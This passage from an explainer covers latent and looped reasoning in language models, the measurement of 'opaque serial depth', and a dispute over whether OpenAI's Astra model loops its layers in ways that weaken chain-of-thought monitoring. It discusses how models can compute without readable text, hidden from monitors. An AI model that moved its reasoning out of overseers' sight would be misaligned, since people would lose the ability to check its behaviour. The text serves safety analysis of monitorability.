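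Ouro has the opposite problem, because small changes to its loop can destroy the output. It normalises its state between loops, and when Viakhirev and colleagues removed this step, accuracy on the circuit task fell from 64.2% to zero after four loops. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so the model was no longer producing either one. A probe on the altered states did hardly better than chance. Removing the step shows that Ouro depends on it, but gives little evidence of what it contributes to an answer.

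### Vectors in place of written steps

Huginn and Ouro repeat layers at a single token position. COCONUT, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead uses the final layer's hidden state at one position as the input at the next. After a fixed number of these latent tokens, it resumes generating text. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts this with looping over depth, which leaves the sequence length unchanged.

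Training starts from a model that writes out its reasoning, then replaces the written steps one at a time with latent tokens. A related method, CODI, trains a model that writes out its reasoning together with one that doesn't, and aligns their hidden states at a key token just before the answer.

Hao and colleagues suggested that COCONUT follows several lines of reasoning at once. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested whether the latent tokens matter. They trained COCONUT and CODI versions of two small language models, each with six latent tokens, and stopped the latent reasoning early. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens as with all six.

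To separate the effect of training from that of the extra steps, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer directly, with written steps, or with latent tokens. On the logic puzzles, direct answers were as accurate as latent reasoning for COCONUT, and within 0.4 percentage points for CODI. The advantage others had credited to a hidden search probably came from training. Decoding the latent tokens on these puzzles would therefore mean interpreting steps the model didn't need.

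On arithmetic word problems, the models did need the latent tokens, and the logit lens could often decode them. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The top numbers decoded from successive latent tokens included 30 (the crossword time), then 40 (the sudoku time), then 70 (the total).

Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated this check. Starting from the answer, their program looked for each step of a known solution among the ten most likely tokens at each latent position. It found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly. It found solutions taken from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists weren't long enough to match just any solution. The program could also take numbers from the question. Without them, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models,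 because their latent tokens contained results but rarely the numbers used to calculate them.

A second program did not need a known solution. It guessed a calculation for each latent token and checked the guess by changing a number in the question. For example, changing 10 minutes to 12 should change a result of 30 to 36. For the COCONUT version of GPT-2, the program found a verified chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three checks had to succeed, and for 67% when all three did. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, where an explanation would be most useful. However, a missing chain could serve as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

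These checks show that the latent tokens follow the expected calculation, but not that the model uses them to reach its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their evidence from known solutions correlational and make no causal claim for the second method either. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) goes further by changing the latent vectors along directions that probes have identified, and claims that this improves performance without retraining.

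Model size and training both limit how far the good results extend. Moving COCONUT from GPT-2 to a larger Llama model cut the share of verified chains by up to 49 percentage points. Both methods learn from written solutions, which may be why their hidden steps resemble written ones. Huginn and Ouro learned to use their loops while predicting ordinary text, and nothing tied a particular repetition to a particular step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may fail on such models, and the findings from the search for intermediate results in Huginn are consistent with their warning.

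## GPT-6 Astra and the length of unreadable computation

Researchers can run Huginn and Ouro and inspect every repetition, but they can't do that with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026. A news report that Astra also repeats its layers started a public dispute. An ordinary language model has to write down intermediate results when a problem needs more steps than it has layers, and people can read what it writes. The main worry is that a model that repeats its layers can do more steps before it writes anything. How much this matters depends on how many extra steps the loop allows, which researchers can now estimate.

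### What OpenAI has and hasn't confirmed

The dispute began on 1 September with The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had told the publication that the model uses recurrent depth, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal vectors instead of words.)

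Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on social media that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny the loop, and when asked for more detail, OpenAI referred to the same post. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, comes closer to confirming it. Kahn paraphrases Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers as saying that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. By October, the newsletter Understanding AI described recurrent depth as a technique introduced with Astra.

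These statements don't specify how many layers Astra has, which of them repeat, or how often. Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later. OpenAI made a partial disclosure on 10 November in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which found that "some architectural changes" improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. The study's summary doesn't identify the changes.

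OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also changed the training data and the reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show that recurrence is the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that chain-of-thought monitoring was weaker for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra in some tests, but that could also happen with or without additional loops.

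Understanding AI also cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model succeeded half the time, Astra would succeed about 90% of the time. Either extra depth or better training could produce such a result.

### Counting steps between readable points

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) compares how much different models can compute before they write something by breaking each network down into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, multiplying them, taking the larger one, or applying a ReLU. Layer counts are a poor way to make this comparison because designers don't agree on what a layer is. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that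 can happen at the same time don't add to each other's depth.

Adding eight numbers therefore has a depth of three instead of seven. Four additions produce four sums, two more produce two, and one more gives the total. In general, adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

The worked example in the paper is a feedforward network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output.

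| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | One multiplication, one ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | One multiplication, two rounds of addition, one ReLU | 4 |
| Output | One multiplication, two rounds of addition | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

A function can have many such circuits, and its depth is that of the shallowest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude circuits that are enormously larger than the network, because otherwise a table of every input and its output would count as a shallow circuit for any function.

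The next step is to mark the values in the circuit that a person can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two marked values that doesn't pass through a third. For a language model, the marked values are normally the tokens.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, this gives an upper bound of

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17 and the bound is 11,662. Nearly all of that comes from the layers, and the long text adds only 340. The true depth may be lower, since nobody can check every possible circuit. An automatic calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues built gives 14,856 for the same model because it misses some shortcuts, so figures from different methods shouldn't be compared directly.

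### Why text interrupts the path

Attention lets some information reach later tokens without passing through the text. But each time information moves this way, it also moves up a layer, so the number of layers limits how many times it can do so. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to appear partly in the chain of thought.

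This argument covers only where information has to pass, not whether people will understand it there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging whether a value is readable by testing whether someone can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or by looking at how the value was trained. A model that learned to imitate human writing probably uses words in roughly their usual sense, though heavy training for correct answers could move its usage away from that sense.

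Even a perfectly readable token shows the computation at only one point. Written reasoning often reveals more, because models imitate people who explain their steps, but the depth measure doesn't reflect this advantage.

### How different loops change the depth

For a transformer with L layers and internal vectors of D numbers, opaque serial depth grows as

O(L(log T + log D))

The O means the formula leaves out constant factors. The log D term comes from sums over the numbers in a vector, and the log T term comes from attention's sums over tokens.

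In a recurrent network, a path can also move to the next token without moving up a layer, because the hidden state carries it there. It can take up to L steps upwards and T steps sideways, each with a depth of about log D, which gives

O((L + T) log D)

The number of tokens now appears outside the logarithm. The network may write a readable word at every step, but this doesn't shorten the unreadable computation if the hidden state carries that computation to the next step without going through the word.

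The table below applies these formulas, without their constants, to a model with 60 layers, 131,072 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The row for the looped transformer assumes that the model runs all its layers twice before each token.

| Design | Formula without constants | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L(log T + log D) | 1,740 |
| Looped transformer, two passes | 2L(log T + log D) | 3,480 |
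| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | About 1.57 million |
| 1,000 latent steps, as in COCONUT | 1,000 L(log T + log D) | 1.74 million |

Two loops double the depth, while a hidden state that runs through the whole text increases it about 900 times. Both designs are recurrent, so knowing only that a model is recurrent is little help in estimating how much unreadable computation it can perform. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also discuss a model that stores internal vectors in a permanent memory and processes them again later. Its depth has no limit in terms of L, T and D, since each stored vector can build on an earlier one indefinitely.

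The figure for the recurrent network is the most the architecture allows, and a trained network may need far less. For example, an RNN takes one step per digit to compute parity, but the layered solution described earlier would need only about 17 rounds for 131,072 digits. ARC's running maximum can also be computed in far fewer rounds than the RNN takes steps.

### Evaluating a linear recurrence in parallel

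Mamba also carries a hidden state from token to token, but it mostly avoids the growth in depth because its state update is linear. Several linear updates in a row can be combined into one before the starting state is known.

Take the one-unit linear network again, with a factor of 0.9 and inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. One step at a time, the states are 1, 2.9, 5.61 and 9.049. Alternatively, we can combine the updates in pairs. If h is the state before a pair,

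first pair: 0.9(0.9h + 1) + 2 = 0.81h + 2.9

second pair: 0.9(0.9h + 3) + 4 = 0.81h + 6.7

Neither calculation needs the other's result, so both can happen at once. Combining the two pairs gives

0.81(0.81h + 2.9) + 6.7 = 0.6561h + 9.049

and with a starting state of zero, the answer is 9.049, as before. Four updates took two rounds, and 131,072 would take 17. William Merrill and colleagues examined the theoretical limits of such models in 2024, in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*.

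Mamba's coefficients change with every token, but they don't depend on the previous state of the same layer. A layer can therefore calculate the coefficients for all tokens first and then combine the updates. A 60-layer model has to do this once per layer, so its depth grows roughly as a transformer's does. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even when it runs one token at a time. It also counts DeltaNets as only moderately deeper, though the extra depth is somewhat greater than Mamba's.

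The method fails if a tanh or ReLU acts on the state between steps. This is because two linear updates combine into another linear update with two coefficients, but nonlinear updates can become more complicated each time they are combined, as the folding rule did in the discussion of ARC's networks. Some nonlinear updates, such as parity, still have a shortcut, but no shortcut works for all of them.

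Parallel evaluation shortens the hidden computation but doesn't make the hidden state easier to read. Finding out what Mamba's state contains still requires the probes and patching described earlier.

### DiffusionGemma and what counts as readable

The measured depth of a model can vary by a factor of more than 20 depending on which of its values people consider readable. The clearest case is DiffusionGemma, a language model from Google. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them together, up to 48 times, instead of writing from left to right.

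Each revision passes on the current block of tokens, which anybody can read, and a vector for each position. That vector is an average of the vectors for all the tokens to which the model gives some probability there, weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the block may contain "cat" while the vector is 0.6 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.4 times the vector for "dog". The model can therefore pass on information about alternatives that don't appear in the text.

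*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates DiffusionGemma's depth both ways and compares it with that of the Gemma 4 model it is based on.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the mixed vectors are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

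The largest figure is based on all 48 revisions, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the figure about a third as large.

To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the mixed vectors. Performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks didn't change when they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 0.03. The model evidently needs only a short list of tokens from each vector.

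Engels and colleagues then checked what the words were, using 800 prompts from real conversations. The tokens above the probability threshold were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. The lists of eight also contained many tokens that made no sense. They explain that by late revisions the model is often almost certain of one word, so the other seven are arbitrary. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4.

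This is good evidence for the lower figure, but only for DiffusionGemma, which builds the vectors from word vectors and so biases them towards readable content. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or much more training to produce correct answers, could make the vectors far more opaque.

Readable snapshots are also an incomplete explanation, because a person might understand each version of the block and still not know how the model got from one to the next. In an ordinary chain of thought, the order of the words shows which came first, but DiffusionGemma can change every token at every revision, and a later word can influence an earlier one. Engels and colleagues found some reasoning that did not follow the order of the text.

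### Redwood's criterion

Sheffield and colleagues worked mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they want a measure that developers can apply before they train a model. They count a point in the computation as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Later changes have not added outputs without a human meaning, such as internal vectors or invented tokens.
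- Nobody has modified the model to treat its words as a code for some other kind of data.

They add that training must not adjust these outputs as if they were continuous internal values. The result is called NLS depth, and for a standard transformer it is roughly

L · (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. The 60-layer model in the earlier table would have a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920.

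Under this criterion, DiffusionGemma has high depth, because mixtures of word vectors are not words. Sheffield and colleagues know of the experiments on its vectors and consider such work worthwhile, but they doubt that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought and expect it to work less well on larger models. The two teams mostly disagree about when to judge a model. Engels and colleagues do so by what they can read after training, while Redwood's criterion must be applied before anyone can examine the model.

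The criterion is stricter about vectors than about text. If ordinary training turns a chain of thought into gibberish, its words still count as readable, so low NLS depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because they want depth to complement direct tests of monitoring.

Depth also measures the length of a computation, not the amount of work in it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because it runs a long series of operations that each take very little compute, and Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, whose greater depth comes from its DeltaNet layers.

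A looped transformer's depth is the depth of one repetition multiplied by the number of repetitions, but only if each repetition reads nothing later than what earlier tokens computed in the same repetition. Huginn's developers also proposed letting all repetitions share one set of stored results. A token's first repetition could then use the result of the previous token's last repetition, so a hidden path could pass through the whole loop again at every token. The depth of that version grows in proportion to the length of the text.

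The scheme seems practical, since Huginn worked well with a single stored set. If Pachocki meant depth in Redwood's sense, his factor of two would rule out such sharing in Astra over long texts.

### A few loops or the first of many

Scott Alexander explains on his blog Astral Codex Ten why a small number of loops might not be alarming. If a four-layer transformer runs its second and third layers three times, the data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, or eight in all. An ordinary eight-layer transformer would allow just as many steps before the next word, and nobody objected when developers built deeper models.

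A harmful plan that took 1,000 layers of processing would still have to pass through the text several times in a model of 100 or 200 layers. By this reasoning, developers should avoid building a model with 1,000 separate layers as much as they should avoid running 100 layers ten times. Alexander's layer counts, 120 for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

The argument is right about depth, and the formulas above support it. Two networks of equal depth can still differ in how easy they are to interpret, because a looped model reuses the same weights while a model with more layers has separate weights for each one.

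Many critics accept that Astra's own reasoning may not be much harder to follow. Several safety experts told Kahn they feared that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the reported change violated one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

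The fear of a precedent is plausible because a developer can add repetitions to a looped model without adding weights. Adding real layers requires more weights and memory, which has helped keep models shallow. Sheffield and colleagues found that open models had barely become deeper in recent years and that none had an NLS depth above 17,000.

Alexander gives two reasons why developers might not go much further. Every extra repetition uses computing time, so with a fixed amount of computation, a model that loops more has to write less, and at some point more writing is the better use of that computation. Transformers also learn to reason in words partly from text that shows how people reason, and no comparable collection of human thoughts exists in vectors. COCONUT partly avoids the second problem by converting written steps into latent ones, but the versions described earlier were small.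 Better training methods could remove these economic and technical obstacles.

Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is also less reassuring than it seems, because GPT-4 came out in 2023 and was not Astra's immediate predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced. They estimate that even a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth in depth.

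Outsiders also can't check the comparison, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers who keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose architecture is public. This would give everyone a known unit of measurement while revealing little about the design.

Pachocki also said that monitoring may become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The November study from OpenAI partly supports him. It found that models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over its chain of thought. But the study also lists architectural changes as a cause, so it doesn't show that Astra's loop is harmless. OpenAI would have to compare models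 with and without the loop after the same training to separate the effects.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report how well their models can be monitored. According to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*, Pachocki promised at Astra's launch that OpenAI would "withhold scaling" if monitoring deteriorated beyond a certain level. The promise as quoted doesn't give a number for that level.

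Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October wanted firmer commitments. They wrote that developers should not make changes that further reduce monitorability while relying on it for safety. The researchers believe pressing this point led to their dismissal. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information.

*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that on 22 November Pachocki proposed that all developers agree on limits to their models until they can understand and monitor them better. The limits would depend on perplexity "and other measurements". Two models can predict text equally well even if one has much greater opaque serial depth, so a limit based on perplexity alone would not restrict hidden computation, and the agreement would need a separate limit on depth.
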